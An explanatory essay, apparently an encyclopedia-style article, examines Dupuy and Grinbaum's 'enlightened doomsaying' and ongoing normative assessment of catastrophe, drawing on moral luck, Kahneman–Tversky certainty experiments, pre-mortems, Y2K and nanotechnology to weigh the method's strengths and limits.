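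The assessment is "normative" because people also have to keep revising the standards by which they judge the future. Dupuy and Grinbaum draw on the idea of moral luck, which holds that how we should judge an act can depend on results that nobody could foresee. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, betting on black is right even if the next ball is white. But we judge a drunk driver who skids across a pedestrian crossing much more harshly if he kills a child than if the crossing is empty. They think humanity's choices about technology are like the driver's, and that we should therefore make sure our descendants never have to say "too late". The comparison shows what is at stake, but the driver could have known beforehand that he should take a taxi. With a new technology, we would still need evidence about which choice was the dangerous one.

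Dupuy and Grinbaum's example of the method in practice is Sir John Stevens, then head of London's Metropolitan Police. In March 2004 he said of terrorism that there was "an inevitability that some sort of attack will get through", but that his job was to make sure it didn't. Sixteen months later, suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Dupuy and Grinbaum could call this the accident their theory allows for. But if a disaster counts as the accident and its absence counts as success, we can't judge from either result whether the method works. They partly accept this, and say that until the consequences are known we can only check whether everyone agrees that they are following the procedure.

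### Is certainty more persuasive than a warning?

People ordinarily warn that a catastrophe will happen if we go on like this. Whether calling the catastrophe certain would be more persuasive depends partly on how people respond to certainty. Dupuy and Grinbaum discuss this response as one of the obstacles to thinking clearly about catastrophes, and cite experiments in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between gambles.

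| Choice | Smaller prize | Larger prize | Share choosing the smaller prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $45 | 78% |
| One stage, with a quarter of those chances | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $45 | 42% |
| Two stages, with a 25% chance of reaching the second | $30 for certain if you reach the second stage | 80% chance of $45 if you reach the second stage | 74% |

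Most people gave up a better average result to get certainty. But the last two choices offer exactly the same chances of winning, and most people chose the smaller prize only when meeting a condition made it certain. Dupuy and Grinbaum call this conditional certainty an illusion and warn that it can mislead people. For instance, a country may put its economy first because a strong economy would be sure to help if disaster struck, even if growth makes a disaster more likely. Yet the same effect suggests that "if we go on like this, the catastrophe is certain" might persuade people almost as well as "the catastrophe is certain", and it would be true in more cases.

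Dupuy and Grinbaum also mention that people tend to avoid risk when they might gain something but accept it when they might lose something. People who thought a disaster was certain might therefore gamble on a dangerous remedy, such as an untested way of cooling the planet. The gambles in the table were for small sums of money, so they are only weak evidence of how people would respond to a threat to civilisation.

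Treating every catastrophe as certain would also make it impossible to choose between them. The publisher's description of Dupuy's 2023 book says that once a major catastrophe appears possible, we must assume that it will occur. *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, his page at Stanford, lists nuclear war, climate change, financial collapse and synthetic biology among the dangers he has in mind. A government that treated all of them as certain would still need to know which were more likely to divide its limited budget sensibly. Some catastrophes also exclude one another. A war can't be certain to kill everyone in 2050 if a virus is certain to kill everyone in 2040.

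The proposal is more useful as an exercise of the imagination. Guggenberger (2017) explains in *Enlightened Doomsaying* that it has us look back from a time after the catastrophe and ask what we could have done to prevent it. Some project managers use a similar exercise called a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and lists the likely reasons. This can reveal weaknesses that people would otherwise overlook, without requiring anyone to believe that failure is certain.

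### Action or resignation?

People who think a disaster is inevitable may see no point in trying to stop it. Dupuy and Grinbaum recognise this danger, and say that people become paralysed when they expect an irreparable catastrophe. Declerck and Macraigne report in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time* that Dupuy also criticised Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, French writers who study the collapse of civilisation, for closing off the future. His own position is meant to avoid both fatalism and complacency, and it depends entirely on the small weight he gives to the accident. That may be too subtle for a public message, because someone who hears that a catastrophe is fated, but will not happen if we all believe in it, may remember only that it is fated.

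*Diabolical Diagramming* raises a different problem with Dupuy's view that people have to coordinate their actions around a shared image of the future. Companies that profit from fossil fuels have little reason to join in, and their opponents might conclude that they can't win and give up. The paper suggests that people facing powerful opponents are more likely to act if they think the outcome is still open. It also reports Benoît Pelopidas's worry that people who see how hard it would be to put Dupuy's ideas into practice may just hope for good luck. In a more favourable review, *Making Catastrophe Possible Again*, Childs (2025) says that Dupuy's book has much to contribute to current discussions of catastrophe.

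Doomsayers also risk losing people's trust. Before the year 2000, programmers fixed a great deal of software that might have misread the new date. When little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. Dupuy acknowledges that successful prevention looks useless afterwards. But a forecaster who had predicted failures unless the software was fixed could point to the repairs, while one who had simply predicted failures would have been wrong.

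### A catastrophe that nobody can describe

Ongoing normative assessment can use a somewhat vague image of the future. Stevens did not know where terrorists would attack or what weapons they would use, but expecting "some sort of attack" was reason enough for police to watch for suspects and for ambulance crews to be trained. A catch-all description can therefore serve as the image, provided it covers kinds of events we understand.

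Nanotechnology is a harder case. Dupuy and Grinbaum expect engineers to set off processes that they deliberately leave outside their control, and to consider themselves successful when the results surprise them, so nobody could describe those results in advance. Revising the image of the future as the results come in would help if the results came slowly and people could undo them, but not if the first surprise was irreversible.

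The method cannot be used under radical uncertainty. Dupuy and Grinbaum require everyone to treat the future as given once they agree on its description, but nobody could describe a radical alien or say whether its arrival would be repulsive. They also argue that people who have no information or experience to go on will do nothing if they are free to, which suggests that announcing such a catastrophe would not lead people to act.
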